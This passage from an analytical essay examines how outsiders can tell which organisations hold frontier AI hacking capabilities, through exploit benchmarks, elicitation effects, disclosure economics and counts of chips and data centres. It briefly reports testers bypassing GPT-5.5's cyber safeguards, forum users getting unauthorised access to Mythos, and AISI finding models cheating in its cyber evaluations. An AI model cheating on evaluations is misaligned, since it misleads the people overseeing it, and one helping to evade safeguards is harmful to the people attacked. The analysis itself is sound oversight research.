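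His forecast was also about what companies would release, and the public version of GPT-5.5, like Fable 5, came with strict safeguards. OpenAI offered versions with fewer restrictions only to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Ordinary customers hold the hacking capability only if they can get round the safeguards. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a way round them that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked. During that period, anyone with an account and skills like those of AISI's testers may have held GPT-5.5's hacking capability.

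### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview covered both finding vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software, and writing exploits, which are working attacks that use those weaknesses. Organisations need to be compared on each skill separately.

The security company AISLE argued that the ability to find vulnerabilities was already widespread. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, took vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight (anyone can download and run them). All eight models he tried spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost only 11 cents per million tokens. Results varied much more on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. One model worked out the whole chain of reasoning, while another,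 which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust. Fort concluded that no single model is best at cybersecurity and that most of the advantage comes from the system built around the model.

The obvious objection to Fort's test is that it starts with code Anthropic's search had already picked out, and choosing the code is much of the work of finding a flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes that search. Staff gave the model a project's source code and a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the files by how likely each was to contain one, and separate copies then worked down the ranking, running the software to check their suspicions. For OpenBSD, a thousand such runs cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other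 findings. The run that found the showcased flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

Fort acknowledges this and replies that any well-designed system narrows the search before it asks a model to judge a piece of code. That is a fair reply for a company that has such a system, but narrowing the search doesn't help much if the model also flags safe code. After a critic pointed this out, Fort gave six models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs and the repaired version in 12 of 18, so a flag from these models has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If one function in a thousand has a flaw, a reviewer would have to check nearly 670 flagged functions, on average, to find each real flaw. Ordinary safe code would probably cause fewer false alarms than a function that differs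 from a flawed one by a single check, and one of the six models made no mistakes. Even so, the small models' perfect score on the flawed code overstates how useful most of them would be on their own.

AISLE's record with real software is better evidence. The company says that since mid-2025 its system, which uses models from several developers, has found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits it with six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. The two searches differed in timing and budget, and curl's maintainers had already run several AI scanners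 before Mythos Preview's search. Still, AISLE can very plausibly find serious flaws in well-tested software, as long as the definition of that capability level allows for a specialist team.

The answer changes again if human help is strictly limited. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. Fort's tests showed nothing comparable. His models had no tools and could not run code, and none of them produced the method Mythos Preview used to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, which was to deliver an oversized attack in 15 pieces. Some suggested other methods, which he did not test.

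Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found that Mythos Preview's advantage was much clearer in writing exploits than in finding flaws. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the trend comes from this index and has a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap, but newer and harder benchmarks show large gaps between the two models, which both scored near the maximum on the older ones. In Anthropic's own tests, its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a rerun of the experiment. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas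 and colleagues, 2026) says that this ability to turn flaws into complete attacks worried Anthropic most.

Models' ability to find software flaws is hard to compare because the results also depend on spending. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. A fair comparison would give each model the same budget, but Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was hard enough for such a comparison.

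Leaving aside organisations with access to Mythos Preview itself, the public evidence up to early June 2026 supports these answers:

| Level | Who else had reached it |
|---|---|
| Spot the FreeBSD flaw in a function that someone has already picked out | Anyone able to run a small open-weight model |
| Find unknown flaws in well-tested software with the help of a specialist team | AISLE, and probably others |
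| Complete The Last Ones in at least one attempt in ten | OpenAI |
| Complete Cooling Tower in at least one attempt in ten | Nobody known |
| Write exploits as reliably as the 7 April version of Mythos Preview | Nobody known |

The "nobody known" rows cover only models with published test results, so a hidden holder could have reached either level.

### How elicitation changes the measured level

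Even when the level is fixed, a test score depends on both the model and its setup. Elicitation, the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to draw out what a model can do, can change a score by more than the difference between two generations of models.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on it, but only with an adapted setup, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). On the standard setup, ARC Prize recorded 70.3 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about an earlier model, explains the difference. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's own features to carry over the model's hidden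 reasoning between requests and to condense long histories. This better elicitation raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent and cut the cost from about $26,000 to about $19,000.

The standard score is useful for comparing models on equal terms, but the adapted score is a better measure of what OpenAI can do with its own model, because OpenAI can use whatever setup works. Comparing one organisation's standard score with another's adapted score can suggest a gap that doesn't exist. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard setup, and 99.95 per cent when Strands Agents, the makers of an open-source toolkit for running AI agents, ran it in their own setup. GPT-6 Astra scores about twice as high as Opus 5 on standard setups, but the two are level on adapted ones. The Opus 5 scores may not come from the same set of games, however.

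Token budgets have a similar effect in hacking tests. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within that limit, and all six without it. On The Last Ones, the best models were still improving when they reached 100 million tokens, so a user with more money or time could expect better results than AISI's. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that an organisation lacks a capability, unless the testers tried about as hard as the organisation would. Success is stronger evidence, but testers still have to check that the model didn't cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

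### Holding a capability without knowing it

Poor elicitation can mislead a model's owner as well as outsiders. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's staff were "puzzled" when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. They read its attempts and found that the test setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. Turning on two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had the stronger capability before it ran that experiment.

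An organisation counts as a holder if it could reach the level with the models, money and staff it already has, even if it has never tried. Finding a good setup has to fit within the level's limits on cost and human help. Changing two settings would fit easily, but a company that would need a year of research to get the same result from its model is not yet a holder. The attainment date can therefore come well before anyone in the organisation notices the capability. Until someone does, the organisation won't announce it, and staff could deny having it in good faith.

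An organisation is most likely to have a capability without knowing it when the capability is a by-product. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Any developer that makes similar improvements may end up with a model with similar hacking ability. Anthropic and OpenAI routinely test for this ability, but a company that trains a model to write business software has less reason to check whether it can also break into a browser.

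The FreeBSD flaw is an everyday example of this. If Fort's results are right, anyone with one of those small models could have spotted the flaw before Anthropic did, by showing the model the right function and asking whether it was safe. But they had no particular reason to pick that function out of an entire operating system until Anthropic published the flaw. AISLE released its results within two days of the announcement.

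## What an organisation's silence tells an outsider

By early June 2026 no company other than Anthropic had publicly shown a model that could write exploits as reliably as Mythos Preview. It is tempting to conclude that no other company had one. This is an argument from silence:

1. If the organisation had the capability, it would have said so.
2. It has not said so.
3. Therefore it probably lacks the capability.

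Silence would prove that an organisation lacks the capability only if a holder were certain to have spoken by now. Holders do keep quiet, as Anthropic did for about six weeks, so the evidence from silence is only as strong as the chance that a holder would have spoken. An organisation without the capability normally has nothing to announce and stays silent almost every time, so if s is the chance that a holder would have stayed silent, the likelihood ratio of silence is about s. If the prior probability that the organisation has the capability is p, the probability after silence is about ps/(ps + 1 − p).

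If an outsider starts with a 30 per cent probability that an organisation has a capability, the effect of silence depends on how often holders stay silent. If they do so 80 per cent of the time, silence lowers the probability only to about 26 per cent. If they do so 10 per cent of the time, silence lowers it to about 4 per cent. In both cases the organisation probably lacks the capability, but in the first case silence adds almost no support for that conclusion, which the outsider could already draw at 30 per cent.

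The second premise, that the organisation has announced nothing, can also be false. An observer may have missed an announcement, for example in a technical report written in a language they don't read.

Silence is much better evidence against an old capability than against a new one, because a recent holder may not have announced yet. Suppose holders wait six weeks on average and are equally likely to announce on any given day. If an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a company reached some level two weeks ago, its silence since then lowers that chance to about 23 per cent. If the company would have reached the level six months ago, the same 30 per cent falls below 1 per cent.

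Silence is also weak evidence that nobody else has a capability. If ten organisations each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having it, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. If each holder has an 80 per cent chance of staying silent and all ten organisations say nothing, the chance is still 57 per cent. It would fall to about 10 per cent if each holder had only a 10 per cent chance of staying silent.

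### When people are right to read something into silence

The argument from ignorance treats a lack of evidence against a claim as support for it, and logic textbooks often list it as a fallacy. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) defends some versions of it and concludes that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small to see from Earth. Nobody would have evidence against the teapot whether it existed or not, so the lack of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1. But if a husband says nothing when his wife accuses him of an affair, his silence is some evidence that he had one, since a faithful husband would probably have denied it.

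*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) models a speaker who would like an audience to believe a claim and who may or may not be able to lie safely. If he believes the claim, he makes it. If he doesn't and lying is risky, he keeps quiet, so his silence is evidence that the claim is false. That evidence is weaker if he may know nothing about the subject. In an experiment, 325 British participants read about a politician who ignored a question on whether the government's tax reforms had worked. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister than when he was a junior member of parliament, and when the question came in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than from a journalist in the street. Their interpretations broadly agreed with the model, but the experiment doesn't show how often such conclusions are correct.

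What an AI organisation's silence implies depends mainly on what the organisation wants people to believe. A company looking for investors wants them to think its model is strong, so its silence is evidence against the capability. A company suspected of hiding a dangerous model would like to deny it, so its refusal to do so is evidence for the capability. Don Coppersmith, for example, refused to say that IBM had found no stronger attack than differential cryptanalysis. He was an expert, and a truthful denial would have done him little harm unless IBM or the NSA had told him not to discuss such things at all. If someone refuses every question on a subject, whatever the answer, one more refusal reveals nothing.

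### Why a holder might be forced to speak

In economists' standard model of when to reveal private information, a company knows its own value and can reveal it or keep quiet but cannot lie, perhaps because an auditor would find out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if revealing the value is free and everyone knows that the company knows it, every company will reveal its value.

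Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains the reasoning with students whose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so an employer will assume that any silent student has about a 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 is therefore better off revealing their grade. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, which gives the next group a reason to speak, and so on until only a student with the lowest possible grade has nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling. By the end, the audience assumes the worst about anyone who stays silent, and is right to do so. If AI developers were in this position, an outsider could almost always correctly infer from a developer's silence that it lacked a given capability.

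Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops short when disclosure has a cost, such as paying for verification or helping competitors. If the cost is c, a company speaks only if its value is at least T, where

T − c = average value of companies below T

With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is T/2, so T is 2c. A cost of 0.1 keeps the bottom fifth of companies silent, a cost of 0.25 keeps half silent, and a cost of 0.5 keeps them all silent. The silent group is twice as large as the cost alone would make it because companies near the threshold can stay silent without the audience being able to tell them from weaker ones.

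Ronald Dye found another reason in 1985. The audience may not know whether the company has anything to disclose, and a company with no information cannot prove that it has none. Suppose values again run evenly from 0 to 1 and half of companies know theirs. The silent group then contains all the uninformed companies, whose average value is 0.5, and the informed companies below some threshold T, whose average is T/2. A company exactly at the threshold gains nothing by speaking, so T must equal the average value of the whole silent group:

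T = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5T × T/2) / (0.5 + 0.5T)

This simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, which gives T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Informed companies below that level stay silent, and outsiders can't distinguish them from uninformed ones. An observer who sees silence should lower the chance that the company is informed from 50 per cent only to 29 per cent. Even if 99 per cent of companies were informed, the weakest 9 per cent of them could still hide by staying silent.

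An AI company could be uninformed because it has not tested its model properly. OpenAI did not know how well GPT-5.6 Sol could play unfamiliar games until its staff changed two settings. Outsiders rarely know which tests a company has run in private, so they can mistake a developer with a disappointing result for one that never ran the test.

### When the strongest systems stay quiet

In Verrecchia's and Dye's models, the weaker companies stay silent, which is reassuring if the worry is a hidden holder of something powerful. That result depends on the cost of disclosure being the same for every company or unrelated to the company's value. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) drop this assumption in *Random Disclosure Costs*. They give each company its own cost, which the company knows and the audience can only guess. A company discloses if its value minus its cost is at least the value the audience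 assumes silent companies have. Verrecchia's model is the case where every company has the same cost, and Dye's is the case where the cost is either zero or infinite. The framework also allows the cost to rise with the value.

Disclosure costs that rise in proportion to a company's value are not enough to silence only the strongest companies. Suppose companies' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and disclosure costs each company the same share of its value. If that share is below one half, every company discloses. If it is above one half, there can be an outcome in which none does, and the criterion Bertomeu and colleagues use to choose between possible outcomes favours it. A small rise in costs that takes the share past one half could therefore silence a whole industry.

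The strongest companies may stay silent while some weaker ones announce if the harm from announcing rises sharply at some level of capability. Suppose announcing is harmless for models with a value up to 0.8 and ruinous above that, perhaps because a government would take control of such a model or thieves would try to steal it. The top fifth then stay silent. Their presence raises the average value of the silent group, which lets more weak companies hide in it, so only companies between about 0.43 and 0.8 announce. An observer who gave a company a 20 per cent chance of being in the top fifth should raise that to 32 per cent after it stays silent. In this case, silence makes a very strong model more likely, so it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence against one.

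Smith summarises a similar result that Alfred Wagenhofer reached in 1990. In Wagenhofer's model, the better a company's news is, the more likely an outsider such as a competitor or regulator is to act against the company. In some outcomes, companies disclose only middling news. A developer with a moderately good model wants customers to know about it, while one with an extraordinary model may worry more about what rivals and governments would do.

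Whether the cost rises this way depends partly on how rivals respond. Smith distinguishes good news about one company, such as a production method that nobody else has, from good news about the whole market. A company gains by announcing that it has cheaper production, because a competitor may give up, but it has a reason to keep quiet about strong demand, because a competitor who hears of it will produce more. An AI announcement often contains both kinds of news, since rivals learn both that the company is ahead and that the result is possible. The Navier–Stokes rumour prompted OpenAI to start work on the problem within days of hearing it.

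In Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton's 1990 model, a company facing one possible new competitor has little to lose by disclosing good news if the competitor will probably enter the market anyway. Silence becomes more attractive if the competitor is pessimistic or would have to spend a great deal to enter, because the news might change its mind. Similarly, an AI developer gives away little by announcing a result that every rival already expects to reach, but much more by announcing one that they think is years off. Its silence is therefore least reliable as evidence that it lacks a capability when that capability would most surprise people.

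### Who gains by speaking

Companies that need outside money, especially start-ups, have the strongest reason to announce their results, because investors and customers who hear nothing will usually assume that the company has no results to report. Harmonic published its Olympiad result, and AISLE its tests of small models, soon after larger companies' announcements. These examples somewhat overstate the pressure to publish, because a start-up that kept its results private would not be among them. The pressure also weakens once a company has raised enough money. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, were well enough funded to hold back the stronger models that Mills reported on.

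A much older case shows how the need for funds can defeat an agreement to keep quiet. In spring 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on uranium, because he feared the research could lead to a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused because it doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and feared that it would struggle to get money for its work on nuclear power if others published first.

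Listed companies also want investors to think well of them, but they have legal departments and established competitors. Researchers have good evidence on how they behave. According to studies that Smith cites, US companies frequently black out parts of the contracts they have to file with the stock market regulator, and their managers sometimes refuse to answer analysts' questions about amounts, places and dates. Both practices at least show an outsider that the company is withholding something. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and estimated that the cost of disclosure is high on average and varies widely between companies. The forecasts also contained a good deal of bad news, which managers would hide under the simple models. Smith suggests that managers may disclose it because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour.

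Earnings forecasts are very different from hacking skills, however, and a listed company can keep a technical secret for a long time when it has a good reason. IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 20 years after discussing it with the NSA. A listed company's silence is fairly good evidence that it lacks a capability that would bring in revenue, but much weaker evidence that it lacks one with military uses.

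A Chinese developer of open-weight models has a different reason to disclose what its models can do. Its models spread when other developers choose them over rivals that are also free to download, and those developers need to know how good a model is before they choose it. Publishing the weights reveals the capability and lets anyone test it. An open-weight developer that reached a new level with a model it meant to release would therefore be unlikely to stay silent for long. But this incentive applies only to models it means to release. A developer could release a model every few months while keeping a stronger one for its own research or for the state, and its record of openness would make observers less suspicious than they should be. This reasoning is based on incentives because no Chinese developer has a hold time as well documented as Anthropic's.

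Intelligence agencies gain almost nothing by disclosing a capability. They don't need investors, and a method of breaking into computers or reading messages loses much of its value once the target knows about it. GCHQ stayed silent about public-key cryptography long after outsiders had published the same ideas, even though disclosure would no longer have helped an enemy much. The public learned from anonymous sources, not from the NSA, that the agency was using Mythos Preview. For an agency, s is close to 1, so even months of silence should barely change an observer's estimate of whether it has the capability.

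Criminal groups also prefer to avoid attention, since an announcement would bring the police and prompt their targets to fix the flaws they exploit. Any that wanted to sell the capability would have to tell customers about it, but they could do so privately. The forum users who got into Mythos are the nearest documented case, although Bloomberg did not report that they had used it for crime. If nobody had told a journalist about them, the public could have learned of them only through their actions, and a lack of observed attacks is imperfect evidence that nobody has the capability.

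### The missing uranium papers

The best-known successful inference from silence concerns the atomic bomb. In early 1939 physicists learned that uranium nuclei can split and release energy (fission), and many soon saw that a chain of such reactions might make an explosive. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov worked on the problem and in 1940 helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself. He joined the armed forces after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he followed uranium research in his spare moments at the front and noticed that articles that had appeared regularly before the war were no longer appearing.

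Flerov concluded that other countries had made the work secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Rudolf Peierls told the story in The New York Review of Books in 1995, in a review of a history by David Holloway, and confirmed that Flerov had been right about the Americans. Peierls was well placed to know, because in 1940 he and Otto Frisch, another refugee physicist in Britain, had written a secret memorandum showing that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons.

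Flerov could not have known how the silence came about. When Szilard's plan failed, Joliot's team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain held back their fission papers, but American journals kept printing them until the summer of 1940. Then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send such papers to a committee of physicists before publishing them. According to Weart, the committee let harmless papers through and withheld the sensitive ones. The physicists acted without a government order.

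An outsider who judged American progress in nuclear research by the papers that Breit's committee released would have missed the most important results. In spring 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that a reactor could use it. German scientists made their own measurement later that year, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen and never obtained enough of it.

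Flerov inferred from the missing papers that the research was secret, and from the secrecy that there was a bomb project. But the missing papers could have an innocent explanation, because physicists in a country at war may have moved to other work. TIME reported during the war that *The Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that wasn't secret. An observer could test the innocent explanation by comparing subjects. If papers on uranium vanish while papers on other subjects only become fewer, a general shortage of physicists can't account for the whole change.

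The same reasoning would have misled an American reader of Soviet journals in early 1942. *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history from the institute where Flerov had worked, reports that Soviet nuclear research practically stopped after the German invasion, so the absence of papers was a sign that work had stopped. Soviet physicists did, however, have some unpublished knowledge. Two of Flerov's colleagues, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had correctly estimated the amount of uranium a bomb needs in an article they sent to a journal in 1941, but the journal did not print it until 1983.

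Germany's silence was misleading in another way. Its scientists withheld papers as the British did, but Germany decided not to build a bomb, as Holloway explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), whereas the British decided in 1941 to build one. Even the Americans had no working reactor in April 1942, let alone a bomb. The missing papers were good evidence that people considered the subject important enough to hide, but poor evidence of how far anyone had got.

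Flerov had concluded from a gap in the journals that a bomb was feasible, but the effect of his letter is uncertain. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, although popular accounts sometimes credit it for the Soviet bomb. Soviet intelligence had already obtained a British report in October 1941 saying that a bomb was feasible. Moscow did not act on the report at first, partly because German troops were approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted it. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work had arrived.

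### From talk to silence

A change of behaviour is often better evidence than steady silence, because what an organisation said earlier shows what it does when it has no special reason to keep quiet. Flerov could notice that papers were missing because he knew what the journals had looked like before. An observer of GCHQ in the 1970s could not have done the same, because its staff had not been publishing papers on public-key cryptography before they discovered it.

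Suppose a laboratory publishes an average of two papers a month on some subject, at random times. If nothing has changed, the chance of no papers in three months is about one in 400, so a silence that long probably means something has changed. Suppose also that a laboratory with a secret breakthrough has a 50 per cent chance of stopping publication, and that one without a breakthrough has a 10 per cent chance of stopping for some other reason, such as losing its funding or its best researchers. The likelihood ratio is then 5, which raises the probability of a breakthrough from a prior of 10 per cent to 36 per cent. A laboratory that never published would have been silent either way, so its probability would stay at 10 per cent.

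The result depends heavily on how common the other reasons for stopping are. If every company in the industry is publishing less for commercial reasons, a laboratory without a breakthrough might have a 40 per cent chance of stopping. The likelihood ratio would fall to 1.25 and the probability would rise only to about 12 per cent. Silence on a subject is therefore most informative when the same researchers keep publishing on other subjects and competitors have not gone silent on it at the same time. It also helps to know that the researchers still work there, because if they have left, the silence may only mean that the project is over.

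Outsiders would often have to interpret a missing test result. If a developer has published hacking scores with each of its last six models but omits them for the seventh, the scores may be embarrassingly low, as in Verrecchia's and Dye's disclosure models, or high enough to alarm people. Related results can help an outsider judge which is more likely. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so if the seventh model's coding scores have jumped, a poor hacking score is less likely and the omission is more worrying. If its coding scores have barely moved, the developer may just be hiding a disappointing result.

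An organisation that knows outsiders look for gaps in its publishing can avoid leaving a revealing one. It can keep publishing minor results on the sensitive subject, or stop publishing on many subjects at once so that no single one stands out. It can also adopt a general rule of silence before it has anything to hide. If Anthropic or OpenAI ended frontier releases, as their employees have debated, and gave safety as the reason, the absence of a release would no longer help outsiders tell whether the company's next model was a large advance, because they would expect silence either way.

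## Ruling actors out by computing power, money and people

An intelligence agency can keep quiet for decades, but it can't train a frontier model without a very large number of chips and the electricity and cooling to run them. Observers who learn nothing from an actor's silence can therefore ask whether it has the means. They usually reason that reaching a given level takes at least a certain amount of computing power and that only a few actors, all of them known, have that much, so nobody else has reached the level.

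If its premises hold, this exclusion argument shows only that nobody outside a known group has trained a model at a given level. It can't rule out that Google or OpenAI, which both have ample computing power, has secretly matched a rival. It also doesn't cover people who gain access to a model someone else built, as the forum users who got into Mythos did, because they don't need a data centre. The argument is still useful because observers have few other ways to rule out actors they have never heard of.

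### How much computing power a level takes

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling frontier AI by international agreement. Four of them would forbid training runs that use more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations, but their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The people who proposed these limits thus disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much computing power it takes to make a dangerous model.

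The usual unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of peak speed would finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in a day and a half, but a run of 10²⁷ would take four years. A site ten times as large would need about five months for the bigger run.

The requirement also falls over time, as researchers find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. If an actor has 1/R of the computing power that a leader used, and the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, the actor can reach the leader's old level after a delay of

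ln R / ln g years

For an actor with one hundredth of the computing power and a threefold gain in training efficiency each year, the delay is ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. A twofold gain would make it 6.6 years and a tenfold gain two years. Threefold is a rule of thumb and may not describe the current rate. A more recent figure, from Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, is that the price of a given amount of AI output falls about fortyfold a year. A fortyfold gain in training efficiency would cut the delay to 15 months, but that is probably much too short, because output also gets cheaper when chips improve or sellers accept thinner margins, and a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train.

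Chip prices also matter if the actor is short of money rather than chips. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the price of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year. If efficiency also triples each year, an actor with one hundredth of the leader's budget could reach the same level about 3.2 years later.

All these delays assume that the gains reach the smaller actor. They won't if the leaders keep their methods secret, or if the methods work only on very large training runs. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, one participant put the share of algorithmic progress that depends on scale at about 90 per cent. If only a tenth of each year's gain (on a logarithmic scale) reached the smaller actor, the 4.2-year delay would become 42 years. Another participant expected researchers to discover and publish a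 method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case a lack of computing power would rule out hardly anyone. Which of them is right affects the answer far more than whether the yearly gain is twofold or tenfold.

### Counting chips

Observers can count frontier AI chips because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three firms produce the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today.

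Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's sales data on 20.2 million chips, apparently counted in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

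A ceiling of a million chips is high, about the size of the largest data centre in the world. It is also uncertain, because the owner on record may not have the chips. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went. If the suspicions about some of them are right, an observer relying on sales records would have been wrong to count all 136,000 as traced.

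Actors can also use computing power they don't own. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available to rent, excluding those used by the leading US developers. No single customer could rent close to that much without the cloud companies noticing. But these companies don't publish their customer lists, so outsiders can't tell from a list of owners which actors have enough computing power.

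### Counting data centres

Epoch AI also looks for the data centers themselves. According to its *Methodology*, researchers start with company announcements, news reports, social media and satellite images. In the images, they look for a combination of cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse of the same size usually has none of these. Permits then add details. For example, backup generators pollute the air, so an application for an air quality permit often lists how many there are and how much power each can supply.

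Cooling equipment is the most useful clue to how much computing a site can do, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from hundreds of product specifications. From the total they work out the power of the computing equipment:

computing equipment's power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / an allowance for other heat

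Analysts calculate the number of chips by dividing the power available for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If they don't know the chip type, they infer it from what the owner was buying at the time.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two fans each, from which the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow given in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time, but it once put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an impossible 1.5 gigawatts because its researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

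In December 2026 Epoch AI listed 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. These had the most computing power:

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 |
| Pryor (North) | Google | 637,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear among the owners, although Abilene is an OpenAI site and New Carlisle an Anthropic one. A list of capable actors based on this column would leave out two of the leading developers. These arrangements are public, but for many other sites Epoch AI doesn't know who uses the computers or how the users divide them.

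### What the counts miss

The data centre survey has grown quickly. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that it covered about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power in November 2025. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put the figure at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. So the best public survey probably misses more than half of the world's AI computing power, though most of the missing sites presumably belong to ordinary companies that are hiding nothing. The survey concentrates on the United States and large sites. Epoch AI says the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

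Coverage of the largest sites is much better. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI believes it captures most of the data centres that set a new size record, and the record doubles every seven months. At that rate, a site that matches today's record will have a quarter of the new record-holder's computing power in 14 months. This growth makes it easier to rule actors out of the current frontier, but many more will soon own enough computing power to reach the level of a year or two ago.

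Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, a data centre looks much like any other commercial building. Their figure comes from one study in which an image-recognition program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a large country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite pictures as poorly suited to finding sites from scratch.

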